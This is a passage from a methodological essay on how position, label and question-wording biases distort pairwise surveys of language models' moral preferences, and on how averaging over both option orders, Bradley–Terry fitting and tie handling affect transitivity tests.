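The pull may also vary from pair to pair within a task. Glickman suggests that strong chess players benefit more from playing white than weak players do, though he calls the evidence for this less conclusive than his evidence about draws. Similarly, a model's pull might be stronger between two grave wrongs than between two trivial ones. If so, the condition for a spurious cycle still holds when b is replaced by the largest pull in the triple, because a choice reverses only when its pull is larger than the gap between its two options, but the one-quarter rate no longer holds in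 general.

### A ranking that only repeats the list

With the list Z, Y, X and a pull of 1.2, the answers gave the transitive ranking Z, Y, X. For any number of acts, if the pull is larger than every gap and the researcher uses one list throughout, the model always chooses the first act in each pair, so the ranking matches the list.

A model with no moral preferences can pass even stricter tests. If every act has a value of 0 and the pull is 3, the model picks the earlier act with probability 0.953 in every pair.

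- Weak stochastic transitivity holds because the earlier act always has a majority.
- Strong stochastic transitivity holds because all the probabilities are equal.
- A mixture of rankings fits too. The model could be following the list 95.3 percent of the time and the reversed list the rest of the time.

It would also pass Wasson and colleagues' strictest test, which requires every choice to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9. Passing all four tests therefore doesn't show that a preference exists. Wasson and colleagues warn that a model's ordering may come from "a process devoid of moral content".

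One pair of their results looks a lot like this. They gave Llama 4 seven acts, each violating a different moral principle, and tested transitivity separately in each presentation order. For one set of fairly mild violations, both orders gave a complete ranking. From worst to least bad, the rankings were:

- original order: sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty
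- reversed order: loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity

Only one of the 21 pairs, authority and emotional care, has the same winner in both rankings. In the other 20, the model chose the same numbered situation after the acts swapped places. A pull toward one position would explain this if the original prompts listed the acts in roughly the order of the first ranking, or the reverse. Either ranking alone would have looked like a coherent set of moral priorities.

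In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) also measured transitivity separately for each option order. They had five models compare the possible answers to 1,140 exam questions in pairs. Within a single order, transitivity scores ranged from 89.1 to 96.9 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for random answers. When the researchers swapped the two options, the models chose the same answer in only 67.1 to 82.8 percent of pairs.

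A model that always picked the first option would have scored perfectly on the first measure and 0 on the second. Some of the high transitivity may therefore come from the order in which the options were listed. Order can't explain all of it, because the models kept the same winner in most pairs, and exam questions have correct answers that create real gaps between options.

Gemma 3 4B is a more extreme case. Brocai and Becker found that its verdict on the school texts changed with their order in 78 percent of pairs, almost always in favour of the first text. If a researcher had used a single list, unrelated to how easy the texts were, to decide which text came first in each pair, Gemma would have picked the first text in roughly 89 percent of pairs (the 78 percent, plus half of the remaining 22). The resulting ranking would have been fairly transitive, but it would mostly have reflected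 the order of the list.

### Asking "better" in some pairs and "worse" in others

Mixing the "better" and "worse" questions can create a cycle even without position bias. Vividness raises an act's rank under "better" and lowers it under "worse". In this example, X, Y and Z have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and Z has a vividness of 1.2.

| Act | Score under "better" | Recoded score under "worse" |
|---|---|---|
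| X | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 1.2 | −1.2 |

"Better" gives the ranking Z, X, Y, and "worse" gives X, Y, Z. Both are transitive. But suppose the researcher asks which is worse for Y and Z, and which is better for X and Z:

- X beats Y under either question, with a probability of 0.62.
- Y beats Z under "worse", with a probability of 0.85.
- Z beats X under "better", with a probability of 0.55.

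This is a cycle. It appears in one of the four ways of assigning the two questions to Z's two pairs, so random assignment produces it a quarter of the time. The researcher might choose random assignment to avoid a bias toward one wording. That would work over many answers per pair, but with only one question per pair, each pair gets the bias of its assigned question.

Asking "better" for some pairs and "worse" for others can also create cycles, because recoding a "worse" answer has the same effect as swapping the acts. With the original values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 and the pull of 0.6, the list X, Y, Z gave the right ranking. If the researcher keeps that order but asks "worse" for the two neighbouring pairs and "better" for X and Z, the recoded answers are Y over X, X over Z and Z over Y, which is a cycle.

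### Letters that change from pair to pair

A label pull has the same effect as a position pull if the letters move between acts. Suppose the model has a pull of 0.6 toward A and no position bias. If Z is labeled A when compared with Y, and Y is labeled A when compared with X, the model picks Z over Y and Y over X. It picks X over Z whichever of them is labeled A, because the gap of 0.9 between them is larger than the pull. Printing the acts in a different order wouldn't remove this cycle, because the pull depends on the letter.

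If each act keeps one symbol throughout the survey, the pull can't create a cycle. Suppose X is always A, Y always B and Z always C, and the model has a pull of 0.6 toward C. Z's score rises from 0 to 0.6 in every pair, so the ranking becomes X, Z, Y, which is wrong but still transitive.

When both pulls are present and the researcher shuffles letters and lines separately, the total pull varies between pairs. With the earlier figures of 0.8 toward the first line and 0.3 toward B, the act on the first line gets a total pull of 0.5 if it is labelled A and 1.1 if it is labelled B. A gap of 0.9 is large enough to withstand a pull of 0.5 but not one of 1.1. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) avoids this unevenness by presenting each pair of texts in four versions: the original, one with the labels swapped, one with the order reversed, and one with both changes.

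### Saying yes to both comparisons

A researcher can also ask "Is X worse than Y?" and record X as the worse act if the model says "yes" and Y if it says "no". A pull toward "yes" then makes the act named first more likely to be recorded as worse.

Suppose X, Y and Z now have wrongness scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the pull toward "yes" is 0.6. The model says "yes" to "Is X worse than Y?" with a probability of 0.731 and to "Is Y worse than X?" with a probability of 0.550, so its majority answers contradict each other. A researcher who asks only one version per pair won't see this contradiction, but the answers can still form a cycle. The majority answer is "yes" to each of "Is Z worse than Y?", "Is Y worse than X?" and "Is X worse than Z?"

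An equally strong pull toward "no" produces a cycle even when every question names the worse act first. The model says "no" to "Is X worse than Y?" (0.550) and to "Is Y worse than Z?" (0.525), but "yes" to "Is X worse than Z?" (0.574), so the researcher records Y as worse than X, Z as worse than Y, and X as worse than Z.

Models sometimes give the same answer to opposite comparisons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models on factual comparisons and their reversals. In one example, a model answered "no" to both questions and changed its arguments to justify each answer. A model's written explanation is therefore weak evidence that its answer reflects its view of the two options.

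The wording of the comparison could also pull models' answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in maths problems, words such as "more", "less" and "equal" draw models' answers toward the word used in the question. It isn't clear whether "worse" has the same effect in moral comparisons.

As with "approve" and "oppose", answering "no" to both "Is X worse than Y?" and "Is Y worse than X?" can be honest, because the acts may be equally wrong. The factual study kept only pairs for which giving the same answer twice would be a contradiction. That is harder with moral acts, because ties may be common and there is no answer key. Recording "no" to the first question as "Y is worse" turns a tie into a preference, and several such preferences can form a cycle.

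### Which biases reverse a ranking and which create a cycle

All these cases depend on whether the bias stays with an act or changes with the question. Suppose each act has a bias that makes the model more likely to pick it, and that the bias is the same in every pair. The log-odds of picking X over Y are then

(value of X + bias of X) − (value of Y + bias of Y)

Each act still has a single score, its value plus its bias. The majority choices follow these scores, so they can't form a cycle. They even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as choices in the Bradley–Terry model always do. A transitivity test therefore can't distinguish scores that contain only moral values from scores that also contain a bias.

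| Bias | Can reverse a preference | Can create a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness, same question throughout | yes | no |
| Label pull, each act keeps its symbol | yes | no |
| Reading "worse" as "better" throughout | yes, the whole ranking | no |
| Position pull, one list | yes | yes, if the list runs against the values and the pull lies between the neighbouring gaps and the wide gap |
| Position pull, separate order for each pair | yes | yes |
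| Vividness, "better" and "worse" mixed across pairs | yes | yes |
| Label pull, symbols change between pairs | yes | yes |
| Pull toward "yes" or "no" in comparisons | yes | yes |

The first two rows hold only if the bias stays exactly the same. Suppose a longer description gives Z an extra 1.2, and the values are again 0.9, 0.5 and 0. If the researcher uses the long description in both of Z's pairs, the ranking is Z, X, Y. If the researcher uses it only when Z is paired with X, the model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Randomising the order or the letters wouldn't remove this cycle, because it comes from the text of the act.

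## What averaging over both orders removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about every pair of acts twice, once in each order, and average the results. This both-order aggregation removes the false cycle in the X, Y, Z example. But some biases remain, and averaging can make a strong preference look weak.

### From two answers to one probability

The procedure has five steps:

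1. Write down every pair. Three acts make three pairs.
2. Ask about each pair in both orders, which makes six questions.
3. Recode each answer from a position to an act, so that "the first one" becomes "Z" or "Y".
4. Average the two probabilities of picking the same act.
5. Check the averages for cycles.

Suppose options Y and Z have values of 0.5 and 0, and the model has a pull of 0.6 toward the option on the first line. When Y comes first, the model picks Y with probability 0.750. When Z comes first, it picks Z with probability 0.525, so it picks Y with probability 0.475. The average probability of picking Y over both orders is 0.613. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) gives the same calculation as a formula, ½(p + 1 − q), where p is the probability of picking Y when Y comes first and q is the probability of picking Z when Z comes first.

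| Preference | Preferred act first | Preferred act second | Average | With no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.731 | 0.450 | 0.591 | 0.599 |
| Y over Z | 0.750 | 0.475 | 0.613 | 0.622 |
| X over Z | 0.818 | 0.574 | 0.696 | 0.711 |

All three averages are above one half and fit the ranking X, Y, Z. The cycle that came from the list Z, Y, X has disappeared.

### Why an equal pull cancels

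Let a be the log-odds that the model picks X when X comes first, and b the log-odds when X comes second. The corresponding probabilities are σ(a) and σ(b), where σ is the logistic function. The averaged result is a preference for X when the mean of these probabilities is above one half, which means σ(a) > 1 − σ(b). Since 1 − σ(b) = σ(−b) and σ is increasing, this happens exactly when a + b > 0.

With a preference gap d and a pull p toward the first line, a is d + p and b is d − p. Their average is d, so the pull cancels and the average favours X exactly when d is positive. The pull can have any size or direction and can differ between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of a given pair. For example, it could be 0.2 toward the first line for X and Y, 5 toward the first line for Y and Z, and toward the last line for X and Z. If each act has a single value and the gaps are differences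 between those values, the averages can't form a cycle.

Averaging over both orders does not remove a genuine cycle. The two imaginary models described earlier gave identical answers to the list Z, Y, X, although one had a ranking and a pull of 0.6 and the other had no pull and truly cyclic preferences. Once the researcher also asks the swapped questions, the first model's averages give a ranking, while the second model's still give a cycle.

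### Preferences come out weaker

The averages in the table are slightly closer to one half than the probabilities with no pull, and a stronger pull moves them much closer. With the same three values and a pull of 3, the averages are 0.518, 0.523 and 0.545, so X's clear lead over Z nearly vanishes.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much averaging over both orders shrinks the preferences of language models that judge chatbot answers. Let D be the share of the time a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the share it picks the second. For close pairs, the log-odds of the average are about (1 − D²) times the true gap. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90 percent of the time has a D of 0.8, so averaging leaves about 36 percent of its preference.

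They also measured the loss in real judges. Averaging over both orders left Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity to quality at 54 percent of the value they obtained by modelling its position bias. The median across 15 judges was 93 percent, so most lost little. In a moral survey, a model whose averages all lie near one half may therefore have weak preferences or a strong position bias. Publishing the size of the position bias with the averages would let readers tell which.

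The flattening is also uneven, as Cai and colleagues point out, so the averages generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. With the pull of 3, the averages for the neighbouring pairs have log-odds of 0.074 and 0.093. Under Bradley–Terry, these would add up to the log-odds for X over Z, but their sum is 0.167 and the log-odds for X over Z are 0.179. The ranking is still correct, because with one constant pull a larger gap always gives a larger average.

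### A pull that differs between acts

The proof requires the pull to be equally strong in both orders. Suppose each act gets its own bonus for coming first, 0.2 each for X and Y but 1.4 for Z, perhaps because Z's description makes a striking opening. The log-odds of picking Y over Z are then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 when Y comes first and 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9 when Z comes first. Their sum is negative, so Z wins after averaging, with a mean probability of 0.521.

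Averaging adds half of each act's bonus to its value. The effective scores are 1.0 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.7 for Z. Each act still has one score, so the ranking is transitive, but it is X, Z, Y instead of X, Y, Z.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes fitting such bonuses in sport by treating each team as two separate teams, one at home and one away. Applied to option order, this method shows that Z gains more than the others from being listed first. It doesn't show which ranking is right, because the answers would be the same if Z had a value of 0.7, gained 0.7 when listed first and lost 0.7 when listed second, with matching changes for X and Y.

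Averaging over both orders doesn't remove an advantage that stays with an act in both positions. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons can't separate such an advantage from the option's quality, because raising one and lowering the other leaves every choice probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real judgments, every way of dividing the scores between quality and bias fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Their remedy is to show the same content in a short and an elaborate version. A moral survey could do the same by describing each act in two ways.

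### A pull that depends on the pair and its order

A cycle can survive averaging if the pull in a pair depends on which option comes first. For example, the pull toward the first line could stay at 0.6 for X and Y and for Y and Z, but for X and Z be 0 when X comes first and 2 when Z does. This could happen if reading about Z changes how the model interprets X, but not the other way round.

The log-odds of picking X over Z are then 0.9 and −1.1 in the two orders, and the average probability is 0.480. X beats Y (0.591), Y beats Z (0.613) and Z beats X (0.520), although the three values haven't changed.

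Half the difference between a pair's two pulls acts like an addition to its gap. In the example with separate bonuses, these additions came from one number per act, so they could change the ranking but not create a cycle. Here they don't come from one number per act, so a cycle is possible. To reverse one pair and complete the cycle, its two pulls must differ by more than twice its gap. They differ by 2, and twice the gap is 1.8.

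The researcher couldn't tell from the two orders alone that this cycle is an artifact. Each pair provides two numbers, just enough to solve for one gap and one pull. For X and Z, the solution is a gap of −0.1 and an ordinary pull of 1, which a model that truly preferred Z to X could also produce. If a cycle survives averaging, an equal pull didn't cause it, but another effect of order might have.

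### A very strong pull on one pair

Averaging can also break strong stochastic transitivity without creating a cycle. Suppose the gaps are 3 between X and Y, 3 between Y and Z, and 6 between X and Z, with no pull on the first two pairs and a pull of 10 on the last.

- X beats Y with a probability of 0.953.
- Y beats Z with a probability of 0.953.
- X beats Z with a probability of almost 1 when X comes first and 0.018 when Z does, so the average is 0.509.

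The majorities still give the ranking X, Y, Z. But strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of choosing X over Z to be at least 0.953, and it is only 0.509. A mixture of rankings can't produce these probabilities either, because the sum around the loop would then be at most 2, and here it is 0.953 + 0.953 + 0.491, or about 2.4. A model with one fixed value per act therefore fails both consistency tests.

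A smaller pull can also break the strong condition. With gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a pull of 3 on the last pair, the averages are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.631. Bradley–Terry probabilities always satisfy the condition, so a shortfall could mean that the model has no single score per act, or it could come from an uneven position pull. Such a pull could account for some of the shortfalls that Chawla and colleagues found.

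Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this failure in principle. In the example with the pull of 10, X's log-odds against Z are 16 in one order and −4 in the other, which average to the true gap of 6.

In practice, the extreme values are hard to measure. With 20 answers in each order, the model would pick X all 20 times when X came first, and there is about a 70 percent chance that it would never pick X when Z came first. Shares of 1 and 0 have infinite log-odds. *A Bayesian Approach to Paired Comparison Experimentation* (Davidson and Solomon, 1972) describes an estimator that avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it adds one imaginary answer for each option in each order. The shares become 21/22 and 1/22, whose log-odds average to 0, so a gap of 6 looks like a tie.

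First-token probabilities are more precise, but the less likely label would have a probability of about one in nine million when X came first. Wasson and colleagues received only the five most probable tokens from GPT-5.2, and a label that unlikely might not be among them.

### Other ways to combine the two orders

A stricter rule counts a preference only when the same act wins in both orders. In the X, Y, Z example with the pull of 0.6, only X over Z would count. If the pull always favours the same position, this rule never records a preference against the model's values, because an act must also win from the disadvantaged position. This is true even when the pull is stronger in one order than the other, so the rule would have prevented both the shifted ranking and the surviving cycle.

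However, the rule discards close pairs and can hide a real inconsistency. A model with truly cyclic log-odds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a pull of 0.6 would show no preferences under this rule, but averaging would reveal the cycle.

Another approach is to analyse each order separately, as Zhao and colleagues did in 2024 with exam answers. They put each model's choices in a square matrix, with rows for the option listed first and columns for the option listed second. Four options make 12 ordered questions. The six above the diagonal list the option that comes earlier in the matrix first, and the six below list it second. Each triangle therefore covers every pair once, in a consistent order. For X, Y and Z, the upper triangle gives the correct ranking and the lower one gives the cycle.

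Scoring the two triangles separately shows what a survey in one order would have found, but it doesn't remove position bias from either one. For each of the five models, the triangles' transitivity scores differed by less than one percentage point, which Zhao and colleagues took as consistent with position bias. But the similar scores are weak evidence for or against it. If the exam options were in no particular order of merit, the bias was as likely to run against the model's preferences in one triangle as in the other, so the scores should be about the same however strong the bias was. The share of pairs with the same winner in both orders is more informative about the bias.

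A third approach is to fit Davidson and Beaver's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the pull b along with the scores. Standard software can do this, including the R package described in CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), where b is an order or "home advantage" effect. With exact probabilities from both orders, the model would recover the true gaps without flattening them.

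The model assumes that b is the same for every pair, but simple averaging doesn't. It also gives each act a single score, so the fitted result is always a ranking, even if the language model's preferences are cyclic. A researcher looking for cycles therefore has to check how well the fitted probabilities match the observed ones. Another problem is that if an act wins every comparison in both orders, its estimated score grows without limit.

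*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* describes a shortcut that needs only one order per pair. It estimates the pull toward the first option from the average probability of picking that option, assuming that an unbiased model would average about one half. That assumption holds if the better option comes first about as often as it comes second. With the list Z, Y, X, the probabilities of picking the first option are 0.550, 0.525 and 0.426. Their average is 0.500, so the shortcut would estimate no bias and leave the cycle in place.

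| Rule | Result for X, Y, Z with a pull of 0.6 | Result for an exact tie with a pull | Can it show a genuine cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two orders | ranking X, Y, Z | exactly 0.5 | yes |
| Require both orders to agree | only X over Z | no preference | only if every preference outweighs the pull |
| Analyse each order apart | a ranking in one order, a cycle in the other | opposite winners in the two orders | yes, but false cycles appear too |
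| Fit an order term | ranking X, Y, Z with the correct gaps | equal scores | only as a poor fit |

### Why ties should stay ties

If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives 0.5 for the pair. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, pooled both orders this way when they asked 23 models to compare 500 possible outcomes. Pooling made the models' other choices easier to predict from the fitted scores, which they took as a sign that the repeated letter expresses indifference. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. But the outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining legal rights, so the gaps in preference between them were probably often larger than those between the options in a moral dilemma.

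A researcher who wants a winner for every pair might toss a coin for each tie. This creates new cycles:

- If X, Y and Z all tie, the rate is a quarter, as for any coin-flip answers.
- If X beats Z and the other two pairs tie, the rate is again a quarter.
- If X beats Y, Y beats Z, and only X and Z tie, the rate is one half.

The last case arises in the example with the pull of 10 if the researcher requires both orders to agree. X beats Y and Y beats Z in both orders, but the pull makes X and Z look tied. Breaking that tie with a coin flip produces a cycle half the time, even though the underlying values are consistent.

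Breaking all ties with one fixed list can also create a false cycle. If X beats Z, the other two pairs tie, and the list is Z, Y, X, then the tie-breaks put Z over Y and Y over X, which completes a cycle.

It's better to leave ties as ties and count a cycle only when all three preferences are strict. Whether ties can produce a violation depends on the definition of transitivity. Davidson and Solomon's version of weak stochastic transitivity treats 0.5 as meeting the threshold in both directions. If Y ties with both X and Z, Z should then do at least as well as X, so a clear win for X over Z counts as a violation. Requiring both orders to agree produces this pattern from the original X, Y, Z model, even though that model has a perfect ranking. Wasson and colleagues' weakest test would accept the pattern, because the test requires only that some ranking agree with at least half of the choices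 in every pair.

A simple way to handle ties in a Bradley–Terry model is to count each tie as half a win for each act. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* says that this can work well for estimating strengths but not for estimating probabilities. Davidson's 1970 version treats a tie as a third outcome, whose probability is highest when the two acts are equally strong.

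### Why random order is weaker

Many surveys choose the order at random for each question. This removes the average effect of order over the whole survey, but it doesn't guarantee that each pair is balanced. With ten questions about a pair, each order comes up exactly five times only about 25 percent of the time.

The imbalance can reverse a preference. With the pull of 3, the model picks Y over Z with probability 0.971 when Y comes first and 0.076 when Z comes first. If Z comes first in six or more of the ten questions, which happens 38 percent of the time, the model is expected to pick Z more often than Y. With five questions in each order, it is expected to pick Y more often.

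Random order also makes the estimates noisier than using each order equally often. In this example, the answers are nearly fixed within each order, so most of the variation comes from how often each order comes up. Random order would need about five times as many answers for the same precision. With a pull of 0.6, it would need only about 9 percent more.

Order has to be balanced within every pair. Liu and colleagues note in *OSCAR* that even perfect balance across the survey isn't enough. In a rotation, each act comes first once and second once, yet the pull of 0.6 can still produce a cycle.

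### What a full design costs

Seven acts make 21 pairs. The number of prompts doubles with each factor that the researcher balances.

| Design | Prompts | What the added factor provides |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 21 | |
| Both orders | 42 | separates the preference from the pull of position and label together |
| Both label assignments | 84 | separates position from label |
| "Better" and "worse" | 168 | separates the preference from an attraction to an act under either question |

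The 168 prompts are enough for first-token readout. Sampling ten answers to each would take 1,680 calls. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of seven vignettes in both orders, for a total of 252 prompts per model. The full design would have required 1,008. A survey with yes-or-no answers would also have to deal with verdict attachment, which remains after word, label and position are balanced.

If A always labels the first line and the researcher swaps only the descriptions, the pulls of position and label both change sides, so two prompts per pair cancel them together. Extra label assignments show which of the two pulls affects the answers, but the ranking doesn't depend on knowing that. Varying the question's polarity is still useful, because swapping the order can't remove an attraction to a vivid act. For a researcher who mainly wants a ranking, asking both questions in both orders is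 probably a better use of 84 prompts than using both label assignments in both orders.

When money is short, it makes sense to cut repetition first. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which replacing some repeated samples with swapped orders, on the same budget, raised agreement from 60.9 to 62.5 percent for GPT-4 and from 55.6 to 58.7 percent for ChatGPT. These gains are small, but extra repetition can achieve even less. In a separate analysis by Žatuchin, going from 1 to 20 samples per question raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

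It is also possible to vary all three factors with only four prompts per pair, or 84 in total:

- "better", with X first and labelled A
- "worse", with X first and labelled B
- "worse", with X second and labelled A
- "better", with X second and labelled B

If the pulls add and are equally strong under both questions, the average of the four recoded log-odds is the preference gap. Averaging probabilities doesn't reliably recover the preference. Suppose the model has no preference between X and Y, but has a pull toward the first line, a pull toward A and an extra attraction to X, each of strength 1. The four log-odds are 3, −1, −1 and −1, which average to 0, but the probabilities average to 0.44, which falsely suggests a preference for Y. In the full set of eight prompts, every combination of pulls has an exact opposite, so the probabilities average to 0.5.

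## When a model gives the same letter in both orders

A model with a position lock gives the same letter in both orders, which means it picks each act once. Its choices therefore average to 0.5, the same as for a model that finds the two acts equally wrong and picks between them at random.

Researchers disagree about what the repeated letter means. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as the model's way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, argue that the repeated answer is an invalid measurement because it depends on the letter rather than the model's values. A model can also repeat a letter when it has a weak preference between the options and a stronger bias toward that letter.

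The reason the model repeated the letter affects how to interpret the pair's score in a moral ranking. If the model is indifferent, 0.5 is the correct score. If a pull toward the letter or its position outweighed a weak preference, 0.5 hides that preference. If the model ignored the content, the pair has no valid score, and the researcher should treat it as missing data rather than a tie.

### The case for indifference

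Mazeika and colleagues looked at random samples of pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no confident preference. In these pairs, GPT-4o often leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward B. This pattern fits both a default letter for ties and a constant pull toward one letter.

Mazeika and colleagues' clearest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. The model can't have been ignoring the options, since changing the sum changed its answers. They conclude that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000.

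A model with a definite preference at $3,000 could give the same six answers. The table uses invented preference gaps in favour of the money and a pull of 6 toward A.

| Sum | Gap | Probability of the money as A | Probability of the money as B | Average | With no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −12 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| $3,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
| $10,000 | 12 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

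Without the pull, this imaginary model would pick $3,000 over the car 73 percent of the time. With the pull, it answers "A" more than 99 percent of the time in both orders, so averaging the two orders gives what looks like a tie. The example therefore shows only that the gap at $3,000 was smaller than the pull.

Mazeika and colleagues' other evidence is that their scores fitted better after averaging, but averaging should improve the fit whatever makes a model give the same letter in both orders. The fitted scores describe only the outcomes, not the letters. When a model answers "A" in both orders, it puts the money ahead of the car in one answer and the car ahead of the money in the other, so no scores can match both. Averaging the two answers removes this contradiction.

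The earlier X, Y, Z model with a pull of 0.6 is a counterexample. It gives the same letter in both orders on two of its three pairs, and averaging turns its cycle into a ranking, but it isn't indifferent between any two acts.

### Eighteen dilemmas with forty answers each

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas that no rule settles, such as fairness against overall benefit, or candour against care. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with each assignment of the letters. The researchers then measured how concentrated its choices were:

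extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here P is the share of answers in which the model chose a given option. A model that always chooses the same option on a dilemma scores 1, and a model that splits its choices evenly scores 0.

In the dilemma about fairness and overall benefit, Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93 percent of the time, changing its letter when the options changed places, and scored 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Each option was B in half of the prompts, so Opus's P was 0.5 and its score was 0. A model with no preference between the options would also have a P of about 0.5.

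The problem also appears outside moral surveys. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which tests AI shopping agents, also cautions that a pooled share of one half doesn't show that an agent is indifferent. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between texts written by people and by models, and the share of items decided by position ranged from 8 to 84 percent, with a median of 40 percent.

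Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's majority letter was the same under both assignments of letters to options. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. These three models also had the lowest extremity scores, at 0.06, 0.34 and 0.48. Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986.

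The definitions almost guarantee this strong negative correlation, which Won and colleagues call structural. A fully locked dilemma contributes 0 to extremity, so a model's score can't be much higher than its share of unlocked dilemmas. With 11 of 18 dilemmas locked, Opus could score at most about 0.39, and it scored 0.34.

Some locks also occur by chance. If a neutral model flips a fair coin for each answer, its 20 answers under one assignment have a 41.2 percent chance of an A majority, the same chance of a B majority, and a 17.6 percent chance of a tie. The chance of the same majority under both assignments is 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, so coin flips would produce locks in about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are clearly more than that. Won and colleagues leave Sonnet's case undecided because coin flips would produce at least as many locks as its 9 about 12 percent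 of the time.

Collecting more answers wouldn't lower this chance rate. With 100 answers per assignment, it would rise to about 0.42 because exact ties would be rarer. The letter counts are more informative than the majorities. Opus gave 40 B's in a row, which would happen about once in a trillion attempts with fair coin flips.

These comparisons rule out a neutral model that answers at random, but Mazeika and colleagues describe one that always gives the same letter. Won and colleagues' measure would count such a model as locked on every dilemma to which it was indifferent. A high locked share therefore shows that the letter determined the answers, but not whether the model was indifferent.

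Won and colleagues also scored the unlocked dilemmas separately. Extremity was 0.62 on Opus's 7 and 0.87 on Sonnet's 9, so neither model was uncommitted where its answers followed the content. These scores don't settle the dispute either, because a dilemma stays unlocked only if the content affects the answer more than the letter does. Under either interpretation, those would be the dilemmas with strong preferences.

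### The same models through other clients

The stronger evidence comes from questioning the same models again through different software. Won and colleagues first reached the Claude models through a subscription command-line client, and DeepSeek through a client that restricted its reasoning. They then repeated the questions through the developers' direct interfaces (APIs), and again with reasoning enabled.

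| Model and measure | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8, extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5, locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5, extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, locked share | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle value because the model returned empty answers when it had no reasoning budget.

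Opus and DeepSeek weren't consistently neutral about these values, because the other results show them making much more definite choices about the same dilemmas. A researcher who used only the original clients might have reported that they were neutral.

The reasoning-enabled results don't show that the models already had hidden preferences, because a model may have no preference when it answers immediately and form one while reasoning. Won and colleagues claim only that the locked answers reflected the letter rather than the content of the options. They don't call the reasoning-enabled results the models' true values.

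Reasoning wasn't responsible for the whole change either. Opus didn't reason in either of the first two conditions, yet its extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66 between them. One possible cause is the client's hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every question. When the researchers added a general system prompt for AI agents to the direct API, Opus's choice shares moved by 0.17 on average, but not toward the original client's results. The cause of the original locks is therefore still unclear.

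Opus's locked share later fell from 0.39 to 0.22, a change from seven dilemmas to four. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers. Reasoning may not always be necessary, because a newer model, Claude Opus 5, never reasoned at the lowest effort setting with English prompts, yet it was locked on only one dilemma and had an extremity of 0.95.

### Investments with a clearly better option

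None of the 18 dilemmas had a clearly better option, so a model that was indifferent between the options in every dilemma could in principle have given the same letter in both orders every time. Buchanan and Foster (2026) included easier choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and then swapped the portfolios between A and B. A always came first, so their results can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

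In some pairs, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In others, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk. In the rest, the model's other choices suggested that it would find the two portfolios about equally attractive.

| Type of pair | Locked pairs, percent | Average strength of preference, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0 | 6.1 |
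| Higher return, higher risk | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| About equally attractive | 42.0 | 1.8 |

Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons with a clearly better portfolio. These models were therefore responding to the content of the options, and they gave the same letter in both orders more often as their preferences weakened. Buchanan and Foster say in their main text that position matters only when the portfolios are identical, but their counts for the other two groups contradict this.

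They also offered models two identical portfolios, the only case where indifference is certain to be the right answer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several others gave the same letter almost every time, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B split their probability much more evenly between the letters.

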